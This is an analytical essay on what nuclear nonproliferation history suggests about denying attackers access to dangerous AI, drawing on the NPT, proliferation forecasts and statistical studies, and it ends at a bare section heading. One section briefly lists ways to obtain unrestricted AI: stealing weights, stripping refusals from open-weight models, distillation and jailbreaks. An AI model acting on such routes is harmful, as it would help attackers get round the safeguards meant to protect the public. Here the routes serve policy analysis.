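# What the record of nuclear nonproliferation shows about denying access to dangerous AI

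## What denial means, and how the nuclear rules and AI development work

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons. Governments have pursued it since 1945 with a treaty, an inspection agency, export rules, secrecy, diplomatic bargains and, at times, air strikes. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an essay that looks for lessons about AI in nuclear history.

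Many people who worry about AI have looked to the nuclear record for evidence on whether anyone can keep unrestricted AI from attackers. Unrestricted AI is a capable model that will help with harmful tasks because its safeguards are absent or have been removed. Such a model might help an attacker break into the controls of a power grid or make a dangerous virus. The leading developers train their models to refuse such requests, but refusals protect the public only while the developer keeps control of the model. Denial means keeping an actor from obtaining a dangerous capability. The alternatives are to defend against the capability once the actor has it, or to deter the actor from using it.

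### Prevention, delay and dissuasion

People use "denial" for three different results. In prevention, the actor tries to get the capability and never does. In delay, the actor gets it months or years later than it otherwise would have. In dissuasion, the actor could probably succeed but decides not to try, because the effort or expense looks too great, a penalty looks too likely, or somebody has offered something better.

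The nuclear record mixes all three. A state without the bomb in 2026 may be one that export controls blocked, one that is still working on a bomb, or one like Japan, which has had the necessary industry for decades but has chosen not to build one. A count of nuclear-armed states does not distinguish these cases, so anyone who draws a lesson straight from the count may credit export controls with the result of a political choice.

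The confusion in the AI debate is mostly between prevention and delay. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the policy researcher Helen Toner, clears up some of this confusion by separating two kinds of target. A frontier target is whatever model is currently the most capable, and the cost of training that model keeps rising. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack the power grid. Once one developer has reached that level, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. Work that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop a couple of years later. Keeping attackers away from the frontier would require governments to guard a few very large projects, while keeping them away from a fixed capability would require watching more people and machines every year. Misuse is a fixed-capability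 problem because a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, not the best one in the world.

Toner therefore gives up on indefinite prevention and argues for using delay well. She uses "adaptation buffer" to mean the time between the first frontier model gaining a dangerous ability and that ability becoming available to anyone. In that time utilities could rework their security, laboratories could screen orders for synthetic DNA, and governments could fund vaccines and stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues similarly that limits on which systems developers build, and on how those systems spread, become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that these limits also block good uses.

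Toner still wants developers to keep holding back new capabilities for a while before equivalents become openly available. She reports that many advocates of AI nonproliferation, when she presses them, want much the same thing, a year or two of lead time rather than a permanent restriction. How much a delay helps depends on the threat. Six months could be plenty for a software patch, which may take weeks, but close to useless for a new vaccine, which may take years. Toner concedes that the delay may prove too short.

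### The nuclear rules

The nuclear rules centre on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in force since 1970. It came out of a tacit partnership between the United States and the Soviet Union, which both expected a wave of new nuclear states. The treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a weapon before 1967, keep their nuclear weapons. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons for as long as it stays in the treaty, which it may leave on three months' notice. In exchange, the five undertake to negotiate towards disarmament, and the rest keep their right to civil nuclear technology.

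Membership was patchy at first. France and China stayed out for over two decades. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and all four have nuclear weapons. The treaty is now under strain. Its review conference in May 2026 deadlocked over Iran, the third in a row to deadlock (Goodman, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, 2026). In November, Iranian members of parliament debated leaving the treaty (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026).

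The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is older than the treaty, checks compliance. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, and it opened in 1957, partly to spread civil nuclear technology. Under the NPT, each member without nuclear weapons must declare its nuclear material to the agency and admit its inspectors. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection that the agency uses to check that nobody diverts this material to weapons. Inspectors can raise an alarm, but they cannot seize material or shut a plant, and governments decide what happens next. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, an essay on the agency and AI, the historian Röhrlich points out that states adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

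Inspectors concentrate on fissile material, which means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, because no one can make a nuclear weapon without it. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with roughly three to five per cent, and weapons designers want about ninety. Enrichment raises that share, usually in gas centrifuges, and a plant that makes reactor fuel can go on to make material for bombs.

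This overlap complicates a common claim in comparisons with AI. According to a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, nuclear programmes divide sharply into civil and military ones, while AI has no such division. Röhrlich disputes the nuclear half of this claim. In her account, most proliferation crises centred on disagreement over where the line lay, and states settled it through long political, legal and technical argument. If she is right, the lack of a ready-made line for AI weakens the comparison less than it seems to, though somebody would have to negotiate one.

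States that export nuclear technology also restrict its sale. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, several of them formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members follow common rules on what they will sell, to whom, and on what conditions. The rules are guidelines, which each government applies through its own export law.

### From chips to a running model

An AI model also comes out of a chain of production, which starts with specialised chips. Developers spend most heavily on compute, the computing power these chips supply. The supply chain for the chips is narrow. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture, and TSMC relies on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML.

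A developer carries out a training run on many of these chips in a data centre. The model begins as a very large set of numbers with arbitrary values. For weeks or months, the training program repeatedly gives it text and other data, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. In further rounds of training, the developer makes the model useful and teaches it to refuse harmful requests. According to Toner, the clusters for training frontier models, those at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, may hold hundreds of thousands of leading chips.

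Training produces a file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Running a model takes far less compute than training it. One copy of a large model fits on a server with a handful of chips, and small models run on a laptop. But serving millions of users at once, like training, takes a great many chips.

Developers give people access to a model in two ways. They can keep the weights on their own servers, or on those of a cloud company they trust, and let users send in requests. The developer can then log the requests, block some of them and close accounts. Developers can also publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Users can then run it on machines the developer never sees, retrain it until it no longer refuses, and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall it. *Unleashing AI for Peace*, an article from the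 Arms Control Association, argues that once a strong model runs on local hardware, outsiders can neither detect its misuse for weapons of mass destruction nor enforce guardrails, and an approach modelled on nuclear safeguards is no longer enough.

"Safeguards" means different things in the two fields. Nuclear safeguards are inspections by outsiders, while an AI model's safeguards are the refusals and filters its own developer puts in.

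An attacker who wants unrestricted AI can enter this chain at several points. They could train a model, which takes chips, money and skill; steal the weights of someone else's; or download an open-weight model and strip out its refusals. They could also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that the copy acquires much of the original's ability. Or they could look for a jailbreak, which is wording that gets past the refusals of a model someone else runs. Chip controls mainly affect the first of these routes and do little about a file that is already public.

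### Who compares AI with nuclear weapons, and for what purpose

Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the comparison between AI and nuclear technology is "now ubiquitous" in government rhetoric, policy debates and the press. People use it to argue both for restraint and for haste. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the IAEA was a precedent for regulating technology, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also held up the agency as a guide. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs, to race for advanced AI.

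The main text on denial is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. Its three parts cover deterring rival powers by threatening sabotage, national competitiveness, and nonproliferation. The nonproliferation part has three aims. Compute security means knowing where the advanced chips are and keeping them out of the wrong hands. Information security means protecting the weights of dangerous models from theft and leaks. AI security means building models that will not help with an attack. The open release of a dangerous model would defeat the last two aims.

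Toner thinks the programme aims at the wrong goal but calls it an unusually clear statement of the idea. She also points out that it targets terrorists and other malicious actors rather than rival great powers. This departs from the nuclear rules, which bind states. Unlike states, terrorist groups have no trade to lose and no diplomats who can strike a bargain, so the nuclear record of dissuasion applies poorly to them. But they usually have much less money and skill than a state, and a barrier that only slowed a government might stop them altogether.

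Other critics reject the framework more broadly. AI Frontiers' essay describes the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials" and argues that AI has nothing for such a cartel to control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect any AI nonproliferation regime to erode constantly and would put the effort into resilience instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) takes a middle position, calling the analogy "informative and incomplete." It reports on a February 2026 meeting in Washington where more than 60 people from the national security, nuclear and AI policy communities discussed the parallel. One difference participants stressed was that governments built and controlled nuclear technology,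 while private companies drive AI.

Much of this debate assumes that the comparison is useful only if the nuclear institutions can be copied. Hatz (2025) tested that assumption in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* by reviewing 43 English-language works that draw on nuclear history for insights into AI governance. She found them by searching academic databases and the web. The works fell into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

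Hatz found that these authors use the analogy in at least three ways that do not require AI and nuclear technology to be alike. They borrow concepts from it, such as deterrence and strategic stability, to describe how AI rivalry differs from the Cold War. They also draw warnings from it. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, as an attempt to cement American dominance. Some authors conclude that rivals will reject any AI scheme that locks in one country's lead. The analogy also widens the range of policies that people are prepared to discuss, because serious statesmen once considered handing the most dangerous nuclear work to an international body.

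Hatz's selection rules lean somewhat in the analogy's favour. She left out works that made no recommendations for AI and works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, so the 43 she kept come largely from people who already thought the comparison worthwhile. Some of them are still wary. Hatz cites two authors on the problem of learning from a single case, and another on the lack of any way to see how events would have gone under different choices. But her main point still holds. If a nuclear policy worked because of some condition that AI lacks, it is useful to find that out.

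### The conditions that denial depended on

Vermeer (2024), in the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared how governments and industry handled nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He concluded that an international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI if the AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. For AI that is dangerous but easy to get, he thought the governance of genetic engineering was a better model.

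Those criteria concern governance in general. The nuclear rules and the AI chain suggest six conditions for denial. A policy of delay might still work if one or two were not met, but lasting prevention would probably need nearly all of them.

1. There is a scarce input that nobody can copy. Each nuclear weapon needs its own fissile material, and making that material takes large and expensive plants. For AI the candidate is advanced chips.
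2. Knowledge is not enough by itself. A physicist who understands a bomb still has no bomb. Someone who obtains a model's weights already has the finished product and needs only a machine to run it on.
3. The suppliers are few, and they are willing to refuse a sale. Willingness matters as much as number, since one exporter that wants the money or the ally can supply what all the others withhold.
4. Outsiders can see diversion. Inspectors can weigh uranium and take samples at a plant. Whether anyone could tell a forbidden training run from an ordinary one is a harder question.
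5. Demand is weak. Export controls and inspectors had far less to do because most states were not trying to build a bomb. AI is useful to almost everyone, and those who want it for harm can look much like those who want it for work.
6. Punishment arrives in time. Sanctions or an air strike can stop a weapons programme only if governments learn of it, and act, before it succeeds. A nuclear programme usually takes years, and copying a file may take an afternoon.

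## How far nuclear weapons spread, and how much of the restraint the treaty explains

Far fewer states have the bomb than American officials expected in the 1960s. Asterisk's essay starts from that gap and treats nuclear weapons as the one invention of the 1940s that did not spread around the world. How much we can learn from the gap depends on whether the forecasts were sound and whether the treaty caused the restraint or only formalized choices states had already made.

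### What forecasters expected

The first American forecasts underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would build a nuclear bomb. In 1946 intelligence analysts expected one between 1950 and 1953. A report of August 1949 gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb five days later. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed about sixty years of proliferation forecasts by American intelligence agencies and outside experts. He found that most predicted too many nuclear states, and that the outside experts erred more than the agencies.

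In May 1957 the State Department's intelligence bureau finished the first comprehensive US government report on the spread of nuclear weapons. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, its analysts thought France, Sweden and West Germany were likely to have nuclear weapons within ten years. France tested one in 1960, but Sweden and West Germany never built any. The National Security Archive (2005), which publishes declassified documents, reports that analysts in the late 1950s listed France, China, West Germany, Japan, Sweden and Israel among the countries with the greatest potential to build nuclear weapons. Three of those six later did.

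President Kennedy gave the best-known warning in March 1963, when he told a press conference that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have the bomb in the 1970s. He was drawing on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. As Asterisk recounts, McNamara expected eight new nuclear states by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four states already had the bomb, so the study implied a total of about 12. Kennedy's higher numbers fit McNamara's looser suggestion that many more countries might follow soon after 1973, because the cost of a weapon could fall by a factor of two to five.

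Only two of the eight countries on McNamara's list, China and Israel, had nuclear weapons by the end of 1973. India tested a device the next year, and South Africa had a bomb by about 1980. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built one. Pakistan and North Korea were not on the list, but both have the bomb now.

China's first nuclear test, in 1964, made American officials worry that one country after another would follow. Intelligence analysts warned in the mid-1960s that as many as 15 countries had reasons to want nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, which advised President Johnson after the Chinese test, thought other countries were unlikely to abstain indefinitely if the United States and the Soviet Union kept up their arms race. Most did abstain, even though the two kept up the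 race and still had some 57,000 nuclear weapons between them when the Cold War ended. But the committee had also judged that a major American effort could halt or slow the spread, and the United States went on to make one.

India's 1974 test renewed alarm about the spread of nuclear weapons. The CIA had predicted that only one country could acquire them between 1966 and 1976. A year after the test, it listed ten countries that might. Since then, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built nuclear weapons. Forecasters also got the timing wrong in both directions. They missed China's progress, expected India's first test years too early, and almost all failed to foresee India's 1998 tests.

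Yusuf traces much of the error in early forecasts to the assumption that technology drove the spread, when a government's wish for the bomb mattered more. The *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61* (1961) graded countries on their technical means and ranked Canada above Sweden, India and Israel, but India and Israel now have the bomb and Canada does not. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, was generalising from three or four countries when he wrote in 1960 that "so far no country has resisted the temptation" to build the bomb once it was able to.

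The forecasts ran high, so the gap between the 25 nuclear states Kennedy forecast and today's nine reflects the forecasters' mistakes as well as the effect of policy. If Sweden was never going to build a bomb, for example, then no treaty stopped it. *The Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas, 2011) argues that American proliferation experts have kept up a biased reading of this history, and that this has limited the policies governments consider.

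A forecast can be right about what would happen if nobody acted, but fail because it frightened people into acting. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) makes this case for the old belief that civil nuclear power leads to the bomb. A civil programme makes outsiders more likely to detect a weapons programme running beside it, and it gives the country more to lose from sanctions. Both effects exist largely because worried governments built the rules that produce them, so the belief may have been partly self-defeating. Nobody can observe the 1960s without that alarm, and the forecasts cannot show how much of the later restraint it produced.

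### Which states tried, and what became of them

The number of states that explored building a bomb is a better starting point than the forecasts. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, found 31 such states. Seventeen of them launched a weapons programme, and ten, today's nine nuclear-armed states and South Africa, acquired weapons they could deliver.

Of the 21 states that looked into the bomb and never got it, 14 stopped before they launched a programme and seven afterwards. Export controls and the prospect of inspection may have put off some of the 14. But those states gave up before they had really tested the barriers, so most of them were more likely dissuaded than prevented from building a bomb. That fits Asterisk's conclusion that the great majority of states weighed the costs and benefits and decided against the bomb.

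The five states that may keep nuclear weapons under the treaty had tested them before it existed. Israel secretly built its first bomb in 1967, a year before the treaty opened for signature, and North Korea first tested a device in 2006, three years after withdrawing from the treaty. India, Pakistan and South Africa built their weapons outside the treaty, but South Africa dismantled all six of its weapons in 1989 and joined two years later. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet weapons when the Soviet Union broke up, and gave them up in return for economic and security assistance.

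No country has produced a nuclear weapon while under the treaty and its safeguards. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, a review of the arguments from the Washington research institute CSIS, prominently lists this among the reasons to think the treaty works. It also names Libya, Iran, Syria, North Korea and Iraq as members that tried to cheat.

Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon. After the 1991 Gulf War, coalition forces found that it had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA defines 25 kilograms as a "significant quantity", enough that it cannot rule out a first bomb. Arms control experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from a test. The coalition had gone to war because Iraq invaded Kuwait, so the best-known statistic in the treaty's favour is partly the result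 of an Iraqi decision that had nothing to do with the treaty.

### Why later projects did worse

Among the states that did launch a project, success became rarer. *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, by the political scientist Jacques Hymans, covers 17 projects begun by 2010. Hymans made a few changes to a widely used dataset. He dropped Argentina, because his research had convinced him that it never had a weapons project, and added Yugoslavia, where President Tito ordered one in 1974. He measured each project from the decision to pursue the bomb until the first successful test or, in rare cases, until untested weapons entered service. If the project failed, he measured until the state abandoned the goal.

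The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel and India began nuclear weapons projects before 1970. All seven succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten projects that began in 1970 or later, three had succeeded when Hymans wrote, taking about 17 years on average. The table gives Hymans's dates for these ten projects and each state's position under the treaty.

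| State | Project began | Outcome | Position under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 1970 | Stopped after 33 years | Joined 1975 |
| South Korea | 1970 | Stopped after 8 years | Joined 1975 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Bomb after 18 years | Never joined |
| South Africa | 1974 | Bomb after 5 years | Joined 1991, after dismantling its weapons |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | Stopped after 13 years | Member throughout |
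| Brazil | 1978 | Stopped after 12 years | Joined 1998 |
| North Korea | 1980 | Bomb after 29 years | Joined 1985, withdrew 2003 |
| Iraq | 1982 | Stopped after 9 years | Member throughout |
| Iran | 1985 | Undecided when Hymans wrote | Member throughout |
| Syria | 2001 | Stopped after 6 years | Member throughout |

Programmes counted as "stopped" ended in very different ways. Libya renounced its programme in 2003, Iraq's ended with its defeat in a war, and Syria's, as far as anyone knows, ended with an Israeli air strike. Some starting dates are also debatable. *The Effectiveness of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Sauerteig, 2019) dates the start of North Korea's programme to after it joined the treaty, whereas Hymans dates it to five years before.

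Iran's case is unresolved, so the later group still has three successes. Israel has since attacked Iran's nuclear programme. In a collection from the European Leadership Network (2026), Tarja Cronberg asks whether the treaty will survive the use of military force to prevent proliferation.

The fall in the success rate is probably not luck. If the ten successes had been spread at random across the 17 projects, all seven early projects would have succeeded only about six times in a thousand. The evidence that successful projects came to take longer is much weaker. The 17-year average comes from only three projects, which took 5, 18 and 29 years, and without North Korea it drops below 12. South Africa, which started in 1974, finished faster than Britain or France had.

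The decline is odd because the technology was becoming better known. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1976 that within ten or fifteen years even comparatively non-industrial countries would not find the bomb difficult to make. In 1982 he thought that an organisation other than a government might get a few nuclear weapons in the 1980s or, failing that, the 1990s, but none has.

Hymans thinks such forecasts leave out management. A bomb project needs many scientists and technicians to do exacting work for years. He argues that they do it when leaders respect their professional standards and give them room to work by those standards. In states with weak institutions, little stops a leader from interfering and undermining the work. On this account, many governments thwarted their own projects.

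He weighs several rival explanations for why the later projects were slower. Inexperience does not seem to be the reason, since most of the later states had run a research reactor for years before they began, while the Americans, the Soviets and the British had no such experience and still finished quickly. Nor does the choice to enrich uranium, which may be harder than extracting plutonium from reactor fuel, seem to explain the difference. China and Pakistan, two of the poorest states to succeed, used enriched uranium, and so did South Africa in the one fast project of the later period.

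Hymans thinks a lack of determination does not explain much either. The list contains only dedicated projects, and some successful governments wavered. Several French prime ministers tried to set aside the decision of December 1954 before the test of February 1960. He also finds the treaty, alliances, military threats and economic resources each useful but insufficient as explanations.

Seventeen cases are too few to separate so many causes, particularly when several of them changed at about the same time. The treaty came into force in 1970, exporters began to coordinate their controls in 1974, and the United States and the Soviet Union were pressing their allies not to build weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* points to detection and outside pressure, which could have prolonged or ended even well-run projects. R. Scott Kemp's work on gas centrifuges suggests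 that several states could build them with little foreign help, which is a reason not to give exporters most of the credit. Bad management probably explains part of the decline. Hymans himself calls the data "hardly unimpeachable," because governments hide these projects and scholars disagree about when they began.

If he is right, though, part of what slowed the spread of the bomb applies only partly to AI. An organisation training its own frontier model still has to hire and manage skilled people, and may do it badly, but someone who downloads a finished model's weights avoids that problem almost entirely.

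### Why the treaty's effect is hard to measure

Hymans's record changes in the year the treaty came into force. Of the ten later projects, three belonged to states outside the treaty at the time, and two of those produced a bomb. The other seven belonged to states that were members for at least part of the project, and none of them produced a bomb while a member. This pattern alone doesn't show that the treaty caused the restraint.

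The treaty's effect is hard to measure because states chose whether to join. Governments with no interest in the bomb gave up nothing by signing and gained access to civil nuclear technology and a better reputation, while those that wanted the bomb had good reason to stay out. Members would therefore have built fewer weapons than non-members even if the treaty had no effect. Sceptics such as the political scientist Richard Betts argue that this explains most of the difference, and that the treaty is more a result of nonproliferation than a cause of it.

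CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes three kinds of treaty member that look identical in the data. Some never wanted a bomb. Others wanted one but joined under pressure from allies, and were then stopped by inspectors and the threat of sanctions. In the third kind, a government that did not want a bomb joined, and a later government that did want one could not leave without revealing its plans. The treaty affected only the last two kinds. No one can reliably tell the three apart, because a government that wants a bomb has good reason to behave like one that does not.

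Researchers can't randomly assign states to join the treaty or stay out, so statistical studies have had to rely on states' actual membership, and their results disagree. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu collected 13 quantitative studies that tested for a link between the treaty and proliferation. Six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Because there are so few cases of proliferation, a few changes in coding can alter a study's result.

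Defenders of the treaty give a plausible account of how it works. Inspections make cheating more likely to be discovered, and other governments can then respond. Operators of civil reactors also have an interest in keeping their country in good standing. This account is hard to test statistically, because when a government is deterred from starting a weapons project, nothing happens that could be counted. CSIS judges from the historical cases that the treaty has probably limited proliferation, by an amount that is difficult to quantify.

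### The best estimate so far

Fuhrmann and Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) is the most careful attempt to deal with the selection problem. It compares country-years, each covering one country in one year, because a country's reasons for wanting a bomb change over time.

The two scholars first needed to measure how willing each state already was to accept a treaty of this sort. They inferred this from conduct because governments do not reliably disclose it. Lupu (2016), in *Why Do States Join Some Universal Treaties but Not Others?*, explains this kind of measure. He uses the agreements that states have and have not joined, across many policy areas, to work out each state's position in a space of preferences, much as political scientists use votes to place legislators from left to right. States with similar records of joining end up close together.

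Fuhrmann and Lupu used this information, with other variables, to estimate how likely each country was to have ratified the NPT in each year. They then paired country-years with very similar estimates, where one country belonged to the treaty and the other did not. For example, two countries might each have had an estimated 60 per cent chance of being members in 1980, when only one was. If the member was less likely to seek a bomb, the traits used to estimate those chances cannot account for the difference.

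From the matched country-years, they estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, nearly six times a member's chance of 1.14 per cent. They also found that members were less likely to succeed in acquiring weapons.

Matching can correct only for factors the researchers measured. A ruler who privately wants a bomb might, for that reason, keep the country out of the treaty and later start a weapons programme. The ruler's ambition would explain both decisions, and the analysis would overstate the treaty's effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu therefore tested how strong such a hidden cause would have to be to change the direction of their result. CSIS reports that it would have to be quite strong, which is the best reason to take the estimate seriously.

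It is not decisive, because a ruler's ambition for a bomb could be a very strong cause, and governments conceal such ambitions. Lupu's own findings add to the doubt, since he found that economics, and trade in particular, is the clearest and most consistent predictor of which treaties states commit to. A measure based on treaty commitments may therefore treat two countries as similar because they trade in similar ways, even if their military plans are quite different.

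Small yearly chances add up over a generation. If the chance of pursuit is *p* in every year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one attempt to get a bomb in thirty years is 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰. That is 1 − 0.9335³⁰, or about 87 per cent, for a typical non-member, and 1 − 0.9886³⁰, or about 29 per cent, for a typical member.

Both percentages need a caveat when used in policy arguments, because the simple calculation assumes that every country in a group runs the same risk every year, and the risk is in fact very uneven. Suppose that five members in a hundred each ran a risk of about 23 per cent a year and the other 95 ran none. The average would still be 1.14 per cent a year, but after thirty years only about 5 per cent of members would have tried to get a bomb, compared with the 29 per cent that the simple calculation gives.

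The historical record fits the lower figure better. The treaty had 91 members by 1975, and 29 per cent of them would be about 26 states, but Hymans's list has seven projects by states that were members at some point while the projects ran. The matched countries may also differ from the membership as a whole, and the risk has changed as alliances, exporters' rules and governments have changed. The sixfold ratio summarises Fuhrmann and Lupu's findings better than either thirty-year figure, though it still depends on how well they measured what governments wanted.

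The comparison could also understate what the treaty did. When a country's rivals join and accept inspection, the country has less reason to seek a bomb, even if it never joins. A study that compares members with non-members misses that benefit because both groups receive it.

A treaty that only sorted states by their attitude to nonproliferation, without changing their behavior, could still help those who enforce it. Kaplow (2015) estimated each state's attitude from which nuclear agreements it had joined. He found that this pattern of membership significantly affects how likely other governments are to take enforcement measures that require sacrifices of their own if that state seeks a weapon. In his account, those governments use a violator's preferences to judge whether pressure would work and how much harm would come from letting the violation continue.

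The effect of an agreement on AI would be hard to measure for the same reason. The governments and companies most willing to promise not to release dangerous models would probably be those least inclined to release them anyway, so their later restraint would be weak evidence that the promise had worked. Membership might still help governments judge one another, as Kaplow suggests it does in the nuclear case.

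## Why bomb knowledge spread faster than bombs

For more than twenty years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, the United States tried, alone and with a few allies, to keep other countries from building nuclear weapons by withholding the knowledge and fissile material they needed. The knowledge spread within a few years. The need for fissile material has slowed every country that has wanted a weapon since, though it slows them less than it used to.

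### The Soviet bomb

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one of its own four years later. The test came nearly four years before the date American analysts had thought most likely, and almost a year before the earliest date they called "remotely possible" in the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*.

Espionage accounts for part of the error. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the Manhattan Project's bombs, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of one of them. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, says the first Soviet bomb followed the American design because its builders were under pressure to finish quickly.

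Nobody knows how much time the stolen secrets saved. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports Holloway's view that they cut months or even years off the Soviet programme. Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated that Fuchs saved the Soviets one to two years, according to *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a November 1950 newspaper cable in Papers Past. The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that anyone can measure the saving, because Soviet scientists did not fully trust the stolen material and redid the work themselves. Even a saving of two years would account for only about half of the error of nearly four years.

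*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) attributes part of that failure to a mistaken belief about uranium. Prewar geological surveys showed no rich ore in the Soviet Union, and analysts assumed that Western governments had cut off the Soviet project by buying up foreign ore and banning equipment sales. According to Holloway, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. But once the Soviet government badly wanted uranium, its prospectors found it in the Urals and Soviet-occupied Germany.

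The CIA had evidence of a large Soviet uranium programme but discounted it. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in eastern Germany reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of a purified material that, at that grade, was useful only in a uranium programme. The United States made three to five tons of it a year. Analysts worked out that the shipments implied a very large programme, but decided that the Soviet Union did not have the ore to run one.

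Stolen knowledge also had little effect until a government decided to use it. In October 1941 a spy in London sent Moscow a secret British report concluding that a bomb could be built within a few years. The Soviet government did not act on it at first. German troops were advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942 and ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

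Hiroshima also revealed that a bomb would work. Many scientists argued in the late 1940s that this had been the only real secret, since researchers anywhere could discover the rest from nature. *Why spy?* (Wellerstein 2015) contrasts their view with that of generals such as Groves, who wanted secrecy to raise a rival's costs and buy time, and did not expect a permanent American monopoly. Secrecy had failed to preserve the monopoly by 1949, but it could still have been useful for Groves's purposes. If Dean was right, the Soviet test would not have come until 1950 or 1951 without Fuchs at Los Alamos.

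### The Nth Country Experiment

Scientists had published far more about nuclear physics by the 1960s, and the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, secretly tested how far a newcomer could get toward a bomb using the published work. Officials called the next country to get the bomb the "Nth country", so the test was named the Nth Country Experiment. It began in the spring of 1964, before China's first nuclear explosion. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the declassified records, but government reviewers had removed almost everything technical.

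Livermore chose two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and asked them for a credible design for a bomb powerful enough to matter militarily. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. They had security clearances because American law treated any weapon design as secret from the moment someone thought of it, but they were supposed to work from open literature and avoid classified information. They could communicate with their oversight committee only in writing, so that its members could not steer them through nonverbal cues.

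The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. It took three, partly because the physicists worked on it part-time, and the total effort was about three person-years. Dobson and Selden held a "hypothetical test" of their design in April 1967 and then briefed one agency after another on the project. They learned the result only after their final briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who had edited the project's report, told them that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Dobson recalled that its power would have been of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

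By 1967, then, capable physicists could work out a basic bomb design even though such designs were classified. Frank did not think just any three physicists could have done it. Livermore selected its staff strictly, and he placed these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They had the laboratory's library and computers, and they noted what they thought might be security leaks, both at Livermore and in print. Unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, they also knew from the start that a bomb could work.

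Building a weapon also takes more than a design that experts approve. Frank thought that even stolen official blueprints would convey less than the public supposed, because understanding is much harder to pass on than documents. Scholars call skill that is hard to write down tacit knowledge. People acquire it by doing the work, usually alongside others who already know how. Dobson and Selden never had to make anything, so the experiment could not show how much their lack of tacit knowledge would have hindered them.

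The project's staff estimated that an Nth country's main expense would be the fissile material. The plants to make it would cost around $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and would need several hundred employees, while the design had taken about three years of one person's time.

### Why the material was harder

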